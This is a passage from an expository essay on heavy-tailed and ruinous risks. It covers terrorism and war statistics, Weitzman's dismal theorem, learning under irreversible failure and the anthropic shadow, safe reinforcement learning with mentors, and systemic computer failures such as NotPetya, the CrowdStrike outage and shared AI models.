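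Estimating the exponent is therefore often a better use of past losses than averaging them. The 547 attacks determine the exponent to within about 0.06, but a small error grows when people extrapolate to sizes far outside the data. The choice of data also matters. When Clauset and Woodard repeated the calculation with another database that defines terrorism more broadly, they got 53 percent, with an interval of 12 to 85 percent.

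All these figures assume that attacks are independent and that the process behind them stays the same. In an editorial introducing the paper, Paddock (2013) reports that other statisticians questioned both assumptions. Clauset and Woodard wrote that it would be foolish to believe the assumptions in a strong sense, but they thought them adequate for worldwide patterns over decades. Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, note that the power law still holds when researchers separate attacks by type of weapon, but not by region or tactic. The worldwide curve may therefore combine several different curves.

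Clauset and Woodard also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021. If deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, they estimated a 19 to 46 percent chance that at least one would kill as many people as the September 11 attack in New York. At 400 a year, the chance fell to between 4 and 12 percent. No attack of that size occurred, but the chance was below half in both forecasts, so the outcome does little to show whether either was right.

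### Wars, and a ceiling nobody has reached

For wars, the estimated exponent is so low that the average death toll appears infinite. The true average must be finite, because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, developed a method for losses whose average is finite but looks infinite in the data.

One study covers 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and scales the deaths to today's population. The Second World War killed about 73 million out of 2.3 billion people, so it counts as 228 million deaths in a world of 7.2 billion. The fitted exponent was about 0.63.

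Their method stretches the scale so that the ceiling disappears. With a lower limit L and a ceiling H of 7.2 billion, they replace each death toll Y with:

Z = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L))

Far below the ceiling, Z is almost the same as Y, so the 228 million becomes 231 million. As Y approaches the ceiling, Z grows without limit, and a war that killed 99 percent of humanity would count as 33 billion. Because Z has no maximum, they can fit an ordinary power-law tail to it. They then convert the fitted curve back to real deaths and calculate the average up to the ceiling. They call the result the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data.

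For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people on the modern scale, the shadow mean is 37 million deaths, while the recorded average is 18 million. At other thresholds, the shadow mean is 1.9 to 2.9 times the recorded average. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a ratio of three or more.

Historians disagree about how many people died in old wars. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million deaths. Cirillo and Taleb let every death toll vary between its lowest and highest estimate and found that the exponent hardly changed. Randomly dropping up to a tenth of the larger conflicts almost never changed the conclusion. Raising the ceiling to 9 billion people increased the shadow mean by only about a tenth.

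These checks cannot test the part of the curve that no war has reached. The deadliest conflict in the data relative to population, the wars of the Three Kingdoms in China, killed about 19 percent of humanity. If the fitted curve is right, wars deadlier than that would account for roughly three-fifths of the shadow mean. The shadow mean is a reasonable correction to an average that is almost certainly too low, but most of it depends on assuming that a pattern among smaller wars continues up to the death of nearly everyone.

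In the same data, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people (not adjusted for population) came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century. Cirillo and Taleb therefore conclude that some sixty years without such a war is not evidence for or against the idea that war has become less dangerous.

### The dismal theorem

Wars have a heavy tail regardless of what people know about them. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that people can also face a heavy tail because they have limited data, even when the process itself has a thin one.

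Suppose that consumption growth over the next two centuries follows a bell curve of unknown width. People must estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and they may underestimate it. Once they allow for every width that the observations leave possible, their forecast follows a Student-t distribution, whose tail follows a power law. With ten observations, the chance of a result six estimated standard deviations below the middle is about one in 15,000, compared with one in a billion if they knew the width exactly. More observations thin the tail, but it remains a power law for any finite number of them. Farber (2012) observes in *Uncertainty* that errors of estimation fatten the tail.

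The other half of the argument concerns how much people value consumption when they have very little. Economists often assume that an extra unit is worth C^(−η) to someone who consumes C, with η around 2. People reduced to a hundredth of today's consumption would then value an extra unit 10,000 times as much as people do now. If y is the logarithm of future consumption, f(y) its probability density and β an ordinary discount for time, the value today of one guaranteed unit in the future is:

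E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

As y falls towards disaster, the value of the extra unit rises exponentially, while the probability of such a low y falls only as a power of y. The value rises faster than the probability falls, so the integral is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that the present generation should make almost any sacrifice to guarantee its descendants one more unit.

Weitzman kept E[M] finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, at which society dies. He derived this minimum from λ, the rate at which people would give up consumption to reduce the risk of that death. If λ is 100, roughly what economists find when they study how people value their own lives, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If λ is 1,000, it is 0.1 percent. The dismal theorem is that E[M] grows without limit as λ does, so how much to spend on prevention depends on the value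 of λ, which nobody knows.

He applied this to global warming, guessing that temperatures had a 5 percent chance of rising more than 10°C over about two centuries and a 1 percent chance of rising more than 20°C. The theorem does not depend on these guesses, which he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Climate scientists have since narrowed the range.

William Nordhaus, who built some of the most widely used economic models of climate change, agreed that the choice of distribution matters a great deal. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that leave out many uncertain situations. In a later paper, he traced the infinite expected loss to fat tails combined with unlimited exposure. If the worst possible loss is finite, the expected loss is finite too, however fat the tail.

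Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the mathematics than about whether anyone can justify a limit. Weitzman also wrote that fat tails matter much less when an uncertainty affects only a small part of what a society has. He objected to economists who cut off the tail at a convenient point and then report a precise answer, because the answer depends on where they cut. In a symposium with Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) said he cared far more about these basic ideas than about the technicalities. That emphasis was wise, because Nordhaus is right that the infinite result comes from special assumptions, and Weitzman's objection does not depend on that result.

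In the 2009 paper's model, enough observations will bring E[M] to its true value for any fixed floor. A lower floor requires more observations, and without a floor no finite number is enough. So even in this model, people can learn from experience as long as the harm has a limit.

### Heavy tails and survival

The tail exponent describes the relative sizes of losses, so it would stay the same if every loss were a thousand times smaller. It therefore cannot show whether a society would survive the largest one. Taleb and Cirillo list many heavy-tailed losses that have a maximum. The energy of an earthquake limits its harm, and a lender can lose no more than the amount lent. Losses from cyber attacks also seem to have heavy tails, though most are small.

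Whether a ceiling on losses helps also depends on who has to survive them. The same list includes a firm's losses from its own operations, which cannot exceed what the firm is worth. That ceiling limits the loss to the economy, but the firm goes bankrupt before reaching it. Even when each loss is capped, the total can still be dangerously large. Reinsurers, who insure other insurers, cap the payout on almost every contract, but if they sell many contracts covering the same hurricane, they can owe the maximum on all of them at once.

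Investigators can trace the cause of a disaster without a reliable average of past losses. The attack on New York was far outside the experience of the people who had to deal with it, but the United States could still investigate it and change how it protected aircraft. The engineers at Oklahoma City learned about the three columns from one building, and they would have learned the same thing if damage from bombings had followed a bell curve.

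A danger can also be unsurvivable without having a heavy tail. Suppose a machine has a one in a thousand chance each year of destroying civilisation and otherwise does no harm. Its operators would have a perfect safety record until the year it failed. If the destruction counts as a finite loss, the average and variance of the machine's annual losses are both finite, and the tail exponent does not apply because there are only two possible outcomes.

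## What happens to learning when one failure can end it?

A gambler can bet at even money on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. If she stakes everything on heads every time, her expected wealth grows by 20 percent per toss. After ten tosses, many such gamblers would have, on average, about six times what they started with, but only one in 165 would have any money left. Those few would hold all the money, each with 1,024 times her first stake. A gambler who stakes a fifth of her money on each toss never loses all of it, and her wealth typically grows by about 2 percent per toss.

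The first gambler's mistake is easy to correct, but she discovers it only by losing the money she would need to bet differently. Ruin is a loss like hers that ends the process, so no gain or lesson can follow.

Small risks of ruin accumulate. The imaginary machine with a one in a thousand chance each year of destroying civilisation has a 37 percent chance of running for 1,000 years without doing so, and less than one chance in 20,000 of running for 10,000 years. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) expresses the chance of avoiding catastrophe as a product of the chances of getting through each step, given survival so far. The risk has to fall fast enough to keep this product from approaching zero. If the risks at successive steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), which approaches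 zero even though every step is safer than the one before. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance never drops below one half.

### A model of learning under the threat of ruin

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that a society's first failure with some technology has a probability q of being terminal. If the society survives, it learns something, and the probability for the next failure is r times as large. The chance of surviving an endless series of failures is then:

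(1 − q)(1 − qr)(1 − qr²)(1 − qr³)…

| Effect of each survived failure | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the danger (r = 0.5) | 98% | 90% | 65% |
| Cuts it by a tenth (r = 0.9) | 90% | 60% | 12% |
| Cuts it by a hundredth (r = 0.99) | 37% | 0.6% | under one in a billion |
| Teaches nothing (r = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When q is small, the chance of surviving every failure is close to e^(−q/(1−r)), so halving the initial danger helps about as much as learning twice as much from each failure. If q is 20 percent and r is 0.9, halving q raises the chance of survival from 12 to 36 percent. If each failure cuts the danger by a fifth instead of a tenth, the chance rises to 35 percent. But a society can reduce q before anything goes wrong, while it benefits from r only after surviving a failure. Starting from the original values, a society that has survived ten failures still has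 only about an even chance of surviving the rest.

Learning therefore protects a society only if early failures are rarely terminal and their lessons carry over to later ones. A new technology may start again at the original q. With q at 1 percent and r at 0.9, a society has a 90 percent chance of surviving all its failures with one technology, but only about a 50 percent chance with seven such technologies if it has to learn afresh from each.

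The model assumes that every survived failure makes the next one less dangerous. This is optimistic, because people misread accidents and add safety devices that create new faults. The model also counts failures instead of years, so a society that fails less often lasts longer with the same q and r.

### What a clean record proves

People who want to estimate q would naturally count the terminal failures in the past record, but even a very dangerous activity may have had none.

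Statisticians have a simple rule for such records. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without the event, the 95 percent upper limit on p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can rule out a risk above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not a smaller risk.

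To show that the imaginary machine's risk is below one in a thousand a year, its operators would need about 3,000 years without a disaster.

People can go wrong if they treat the limit as an estimate of the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's overstatement of risk compounds when analysts combine several probabilities. Suppose engineers test ten parts 300 times each without a failure. Adding the ten limits of 1 percent gives 10 percent for the whole device. But if the parts had a combined risk of 10 percent, 3,000 tests without a failure would be almost impossible. The correct limit for the ten together is still about 1 percent, provided they fail independently and the tests resemble real use.

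*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything known about the danger, including evidence from outside the record, because supposedly neutral starting points give different answers. Someone who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely should conclude, after n clean trials, that the next n have about a 50 percent chance of also being clean. Another standard starting point, which gives more weight to values of p near zero and one, puts the chance at 71 percent. Even the higher figure leaves a 29 percent chance of at least one event in the next n trials, which is a large risk if the event is terminal.

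### Bostrom's objection to trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. He called a risk existential if a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. For such risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Societies had developed habits for dealing with danger through repeated experience of car accidents, epidemics, Chernobyl and two world wars, all of which humanity as a whole survived. Waiting to see what happens would not work for existential risks, so people would have to foresee new threats and pay to prevent them before they caused any damage.

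Bostrom is right about the terminal event itself, almost by definition. But people can sometimes learn about a terminal danger from a smaller error, and his own paper contains an example. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. The virus was harmless to people, but because mousepox and smallpox are related, it drew attention to the possibility that a similar change could make smallpox deadlier, without anyone having to release an altered smallpox virus.

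Bostrom also described a case in which people had to rely entirely on theory instead of experience. Before the first atomic explosion, some of the bomb's builders worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Testing the bomb would show whether it did, but if it did, everyone would die. He counts this as an existential risk, even though scientists now know that igniting the atmosphere was physically impossible, because people have to act on what they know at the time.

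### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that survivors should trust their own history even less than the 3/n rule suggests, because nobody can find an event in their past that would have prevented them from existing. They called this unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow and claimed that it makes the worst natural hazards look rarer than they are.

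In the paper's example, the chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in a million years is 50 percent, and the chance that humans survive it is 10 percent. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, eruptions would strike 500 and end intelligent life on 450. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 50, or 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times the rate those observers would find in their records. This ratio grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier, and the paper concludes that historical records deserve no confidence for events that would certainly kill everyone. It lists asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares among the hazards affected by this bias. It also discusses evidence that does not depend on Earth's survival, such as telescope surveys of nearby asteroids.

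The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors will tend to see fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest. He argues that they should not therefore multiply the frequency they see by 5.5, because that would ignore the evidence of safety that long survival provides.

Suppose survivors look back over eleven million-year periods and find one eruption. If the chance of an eruption in each period is one half, humans had only about a 0.14 percent chance of lasting that long. If it is one in eleven, they had a 39 percent chance. Surviving with exactly one eruption on record is about seventy times more likely if the chance is one in eleven than if it is one half. The record makes eruptions look rarer, but humans would have been much less likely to survive if eruptions were common. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel.

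He compares the situation to a man who tosses a coin to find out how biased it is, while his dog sometimes barks when it sees heads. The dog happens to stay silent. Silence is more likely if there were few heads, but the man has counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. Similarly, once people have counted the eruptions, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions occur from the fact that none was fatal.

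One could object that the coin-tosser would exist whatever the dog did. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian called Jill who studies the same record of eruptions on Earth. Her existence does not depend on that record, and she would estimate the chance of an eruption from the observed frequency. A human called Jack has all her evidence, plus the knowledge that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that extra knowledge should change Jack's estimate.

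The disagreement is about whether survivors are like a sample chosen because its members had survived. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians and finds that none of them died young of a heart attack has learned nothing about their diet. If he had picked the same ten at random in their youth, their long lives would be good evidence about it. Thomas's answer relies on the principle that people should match their beliefs to the known chances in the ordinary way, even when those chances affect how many observers there are. He admits this principle is controversial. His point about the factor of 5.5 is convincing, because that number is the answer to a different question from the one a forecaster asks, but it is harder to settle whether the principle is right.

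Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to avoid the supposed bias when estimating the risk of cosmic disasters. Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven might trigger one. They reasoned that if such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. From this they calculated, with 95 percent confidence, that the average time between disasters was at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas finds that using all the evidence in their model raises this lower limit to 4.5 billion years.

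*A Pin and a Balloon* accepts the anthropic shadow but finds that in most plausible cases Earth would remain habitable for millions of years. It also argues that survivors may live in a world where a catastrophe is overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, like a pin touching an over-inflated balloon. That argument loses much of its basis if Thomas is right.

The dispute hardly matters for new technologies, because their records are too short to establish that the risk is low, even without any bias. Fifty years without a terminal accident are still consistent with an annual risk as high as about 6 percent.

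### Learners and traps

Researchers have proved a stricter version of Bostrom's claim for computer programs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour. Its regret is how much less reward it has earned than the best possible behaviour would have. Researchers usually try to guarantee that regret grows more slowly than time, so that the average regret per step shrinks to zero.

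Kosoy (2019) explains in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* why no program can have this guarantee in every environment. Suppose one button gives 1 point per press, while another leads to a state, which Kosoy calls a trap, where the program can never earn points again. In a second environment, the buttons are swapped. A program that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, so every program must do badly in at least one of them. The guarantees of many standard methods depend on the assumption that traps don't exist or don't matter. Given enough time, these methods enter every trap they encounter because they keep exploring.

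Plaut and colleagues describe three kinds of assumption that restore a guarantee. The most common is that the learner can recover from any error, perhaps because someone regularly resets it to the start. Some researchers get the same effect by judging the learner only on what it does after its mistakes. A learner stuck in a trap can then count as a success, since nothing it could do there would be better. The second kind of assumption is that the learner has enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe, such as a list of forbidden actions. The third is that the learner can ask a mentor for help.

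Kosoy's learner acts by itself only when confident that an action is safe, and otherwise lets an adviser choose. The adviser must never enter a trap and must sometimes choose the best action. The learner must also know in advance that its environment is one of a finite number of possibilities. Under these conditions, a planning horizon 10,000 times longer requires only about ten times as many requests for help.

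Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many situations, so their learner may never meet the same one twice. They therefore assume that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. The learner follows its own judgement in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Without some assumption about similarity, the learner cannot avoid catastrophe even with a mentor, because advice about one situation would not help it in the next. The r in the ruin model depends on the same kind of similarity.

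This guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If a single number describes each situation, the share of steps on which the learner makes a request can fall to about 3 percent over a million steps, ignoring constant factors. If each situation takes ten numbers to describe, the same formula gives 53 percent. The learner must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing system can do.

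A society using a technology for the first time usually has no mentor who has used it safely before. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) lets a cautious learner decline to act instead of relying on a mentor, and proves a guarantee even when a single mistake can do arbitrarily large harm. But the guarantee requires the mix of situations to stay the same over time, which rarely happens while people are still changing a technology. Refusing to act can also do harm, as Wildavsky insisted.

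Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a learner without a mentor could rely on experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. Their example is someone who recovers from serious food poisoning and is more careful with food afterwards. She can learn from the illness because the meal that caused it resembles one that could have killed her. People disagree about the same question when they argue over whether advanced AI will involve a critical try, an attempt whose failure would prevent further attempts.

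## Can one computer failure harm everyone at once?

Most computer failures hit one organisation, which can lose only what it has. A systemic event is one incident that hits many organisations at once through something they share, such as a program or a supplier, so the size of a single victim no longer limits the harm.

Suppose that 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of a computer failure that stops work for a week. If the failures are independent, about ten companies stop in a typical year, and almost never more than 25. If one shared program causes all the failures, all 1,000 companies stop together once a century on average. The average number of stoppages per year is ten in both cases. But when failures are independent, the companies still working can serve the customers of those that stopped, and investigators have about ten new cases a year to compare. A shared failure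 leaves no competitor able to help, and investigators get only one such event to study per century on average.

### Measured losses

Losses at single organisations are already heavy-tailed. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and 2008, mainly in the United States. The largest, at the retailer TJX, probably exposed more than 90 million identities. Above about 70,000 identities, incident sizes followed a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1, so doubling the size threshold reduced the number of incidents above it by only about 40 percent. Because the exponent is below 1, the total number of identities exposed grows faster than the number of incidents, and ten times as many incidents would expose about 25 times as many identities.

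The same data also showed a limit on the size of losses. The largest losses grew with an organisation's number of employees, roughly as that number to the power 1.3. Maillart and Sornette inferred that once thieves had broken in, they could take many identities almost as easily as a few, up to the number the organisation held.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached a less alarming conclusion from 2,253 American data breaches between 2005 and 2015. They tried more than twenty curves, and only the log-normal, which eventually falls faster than a power law, fitted the whole range. They consider the earlier power law indistinguishable from the tail of their log-normal. But the log-normal fitted less well above a million records, where the difference between the two curves matters most.

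Edwards and colleagues also found no growth in the size or frequency of breaches over the decade, despite alarming reports. One report implied that the number of stolen records had risen 282 percent in a year. When they simulated breaches with no change in the underlying danger, about 18 percent of years showed a rise that large. The same random variation makes it hard for a company or government to tell whether its new defences work.

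Their forecast gave a 16 percent chance of a breach of at least 130 million records in the three years from September 2015. In 2017, thieves took data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax. One breach that had a 16 percent chance of happening is only weak evidence for choosing between the curves.

Financial losses are just as uneven. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) covers 1,877 data breaches with a known cost. The average cost was $11.4 million, sixty times the median of $190,000. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two studies that estimate the tail exponent for cyber losses at between 0.6 and 0.7. Larger breaches cost less per record, however. In one formula that Edwards and colleagues use, a breach with ten times as many records costs 5.7 times as much. Combining that formula with Maillart and Sornette's exponent gives a tail exponent of about 0.9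 for costs, still too low for a finite average unless costs have an upper limit.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund think the largest cyber losses have grown. In *Cyber Risk*, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues (2024) estimate the largest loss that any one firm in a country would suffer in a year. The loss expected once in ten years rose from $536 million in 2017 to $2.5 billion in 2021. The median loss was about $0.4 million. A few very large losses can change such an estimate considerably. The increase does not necessarily contradict Edwards and colleagues, who counted records instead of money and whose data ended in 2015.

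A loss of $2.5 billion is about eight times the average firm's yearly operating income. It could bankrupt the firm while hardly affecting the country. Barbosa and colleagues found that no cyber incident had yet threatened a whole financial system. They also found that firms attacked in the previous two years were less likely to be attacked again, which they attribute partly to better defences. So individual firms seem to learn from failures they survive.

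### NotPetya

In June 2017 attackers took over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used to file taxes, and used it to install malware called NotPetya on its users' computers. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. NotPetya spread across company networks by exploiting a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. It also collected passwords from infected machines, which let it enter machines that already had the fix.

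Multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks, so the malware soon reached at least 65 countries. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files. The shipping company Maersk lost nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. It recovered one from an office in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine before the malware could reach it.

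The White House put the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Johansmeyer (2026) accepts this figure in *Rewriting History* and discards a RAND range of $3 billion to $57 billion as an outlier. Leaving out the range does not reduce the uncertainty about the true loss. The American government also called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, but according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, it cost less than the average of 21 large cyber events since 1998.

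That ranking depends on some doubtful old estimates. Johansmeyer's later list has 24 events, each of which hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. SoBig and MyDoom, two email worms of 2003 and 2004, top the list at about $73 billion each. Fourteen of the 24 happened before 2005. He concludes that such events have become rarer and less severe and do not threaten a society's existence.

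But for eight events the only estimates come from mi2g, a security firm that other experts accused of spreading fear. If mi2g exaggerated, past losses were smaller than they look, which supports Johansmeyer's view that societies can absorb them. Losses would also have fallen less since then than the estimates suggest, because the early worms account for much of the decline.

### Estimates of something worse

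In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the chance of an event larger than any so far. They used a language model to read insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group those with a common cause, which gave them more than 150 incidents with at least two victims. The largest was the ransomware gang CL0P's 2023 theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The researchers measured each incident by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims available each year, because insurance claims do not show the full economic loss.

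The best-fitting power law had a tail exponent of 0.74, although a log-normal curve fitted about as well. Henderson and colleagues then resampled the incidents 10,000 times, fitted a power law each time and calculated the expected wait for incidents of various sizes. The last column below scales their figure for a MOVEit-sized incident using the exponent of 0.74 directly.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Average wait across the fitted curves | Standard deviation | Wait implied by an exponent of 0.74 |
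|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years | 23 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years | 127 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years | 697 years |

They value an incident like MOVEit at $2 billion and conclude that a loss of $200 billion should happen about once in 206 years. They point out that two natural disasters in the past twenty years cost more than that.

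This estimate is more reassuring than it should be, because averaging the waits from fitted curves that disagree makes the danger look smaller. If half the curves imply a wait of 50 years and half imply 350, the average wait is 200 years, but the average chance is one in 88 per year, not one in 200. The conversion to dollars also assumes that an incident with a hundred times as many victims costs a hundred times as much. It might cost less if each victim loses little, or more if the victims include suppliers that everyone else needs to recover.

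Other researchers start from an imagined attack instead of past losses. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which an attack on the global financial system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. In the American Academy of Actuaries' *The economic impact of extreme cyber risks*, Martin Eling describes how he, Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco modelled six extreme attacks and found losses that were large but generally insurable. Henderson and colleagues give the range as $0.7 billion to $35 billion, so the Lloyd's figure is a hundred times the highest of these losses. No such attack has happened, so these figures depend mostly on the modellers' assumptions about how far an attack would spread and how long repairs would take.

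Johansmeyer doubts such extreme predictions because they extrapolate far from little data, but the lack of data also makes them hard to dismiss. The Lloyd's loss would be about 48 times the largest of the 24 events on his list. If such losses follow a power law with an exponent of 0.74, the chance that the next event will be at least that large is about 0.2 percent. The chance would be smaller with a log-normal tail, but 24 events are too few to show which curve is right.

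### The CrowdStrike outage

The outage of 19 July 2024 involved no attacker. The security company CrowdStrike sells a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of the program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early when a computer starts so that it can detect malware that also starts early. If an ordinary program fails, the user can usually close it and carry on, but a failure in the kernel can stop the whole machine. To keep up with new methods of attack, the company also sends out small files of detection rules, which the program can read without a new version being installed.

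CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch introduced in February. Engineers had defined a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and in the first rules that customers received, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches any value, so the program never had to read the missing value and nobody noticed the mistake.

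On 19 July the company sent out two more rules of this type, and one of them required a particular value in the 21st field. An automatic check passed the file because its designers had also assumed that the program would supply 21 values. On customers' computers, the program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, so it read memory beyond the end of the list and Windows crashed. When the machines restarted, the program loaded and they crashed again.

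CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* also gives a figure of more than 8 million. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost systems they needed.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Many could not stay on long enough to download the replacement, so technicians had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they usually had to find its recovery key first. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows computers connected to the company's service was over 97 percent of normal after five days and about 99 percent after ten. These figures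 include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back in use must have been lower.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. Cyence, which models cyber risk for insurers, put the economic loss at about $1.7 billion. Parametrix, another risk-modelling firm, estimated $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies alone, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, a third firm, estimated total insured losses at $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion.

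Johansmeyer prefers Cyence's figure because he thinks Parametrix's conflicts with what insurers expected to pay. This is a weak reason, since Parametrix's estimate of the insured share falls within CyberCube's range. Delta Air Lines alone put its losses at about $500 million, which would be nearly a third of the worldwide damage under Cyence's estimate.

### Why the harm stopped

Even the higher estimate is about half the White House's figure for NotPetya. CrowdStrike's file could not copy itself to other computers, so withdrawing it prevented further crashes. A computer that was switched off during those 78 minutes was safe. NotPetya kept spreading after it left the update system, and Henderson and colleagues note that some companies shut down their computers by hand to avoid infection.

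The crashed computers also still had their data. Johansmeyer argues in War on the Rocks that this kind of reversibility limits the cost of cyber catastrophes. After Hurricane Ida, crews had to repair damage in tens of thousands of places, some of them hard to reach. The CrowdStrike outage left millions of machines to repair, but nearly all of them were intact, in buildings with power and working telephones. Technicians could read the repair instructions on one of the many computers that still worked.

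It also made the cause unusually easy to find. Investigators had millions of copies of the same failure and the file that caused it, and they could reproduce the crash at will. In the example of 1,000 companies, a shared cause gives investigators only one case, but they can document it very well. One correction can then fix every copy of the fault.

However, the next outage could be worse. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the fault let the program read memory it should not have read, but did not let it write to memory arbitrarily. A different fault in the same part of the system could have damaged stored data on just as many machines in the same 78 minutes. NotPetya had already destroyed data after arriving through a trusted update, though most users of the program that first delivered it were in one country. An update with CrowdStrike's reach and NotPetya's effects might disable the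 computers that people would use to make repairs. Offline backups would help many victims recover, but nobody has tested whether enough organisations could restore them at the same time.

### What other companies learned

CrowdStrike added a check on the number of fields, tests that put specific values in every field, and a guard that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, all of which prevent the same mistake. The company also began sending new rules to small groups of computers and checking the results before sending them to more, which would limit the harm from mistakes nobody has thought of. Customers had long been able to delay new versions of the program itself, and they could now also control when its rule files arrived.

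Microsoft asked security companies to release their updates in stages too. It also built a way for Windows computers to download a repair automatically when they cannot start, and began work on letting security programs run outside the kernel.

In late 2025, companies that run large parts of the internet had several failures. On 20 October, two automatic processes at Amazon's cloud business interfered with each other and erased the network address of an important database service, which disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of the day. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft's cloud business got past the company's safety checks and disrupted its services for hours.

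The failure on 18 November at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, closely resembled CrowdStrike's. A database change doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors. The program that read the file had room for only 200 entries and crashed when it received more. Cloudflare generated a new version of the file every few minutes and sent it to its whole network, so the fault spread quickly. On 5 December, a settings change that also went to the whole network at once caused another outage, which lasted about 25 minutes. Cloudflare then promised to release such changes in stages, as it already did with new software.

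Companies mostly learned from their own failures. Change Healthcare had similarly not applied the lesson of Colonial Pipeline. CrowdStrike had published a clear account of its mistake fifteen months before Cloudflare made a similar one. Cloudflare's engineers surely knew about staged releases, but they had not treated a routine data file as something that could crash the network. The outages were still short, and customers lost access to services but lost little data. Engineers could also repair these systems centrally, without visiting millions of machines.

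### Shared AI models

Many businesses now build products on a small number of AI models, so a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it, just as a faulty update can affect every computer that receives it. In a small example from the study by Henderson and colleagues, they checked 300 claims that their language model had linked to shared incidents and found four mistakes. The model had assigned one claim about an attack on Ascension, a hospital group, to the attack on Change Healthcare, probably because the descriptions were alike. If many insurers used the same model to sort claims, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and comparing their results would not reveal them.

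Identical copies of a model also help an attacker, because wording that misleads one copy will often mislead the others, much as one flaw in Windows let NotPetya into thousands of networks.

But a flawed model would not usually fail everywhere at once. CrowdStrike's rule crashed computers as soon as Windows gave the program something to compare with it. Users send a model different requests, so its flaw may appear in only a few answers. This spreads out the harm but makes the common cause harder to notice, because a wrong medical summary, unlike a crashed computer, may look exactly like a correct one.

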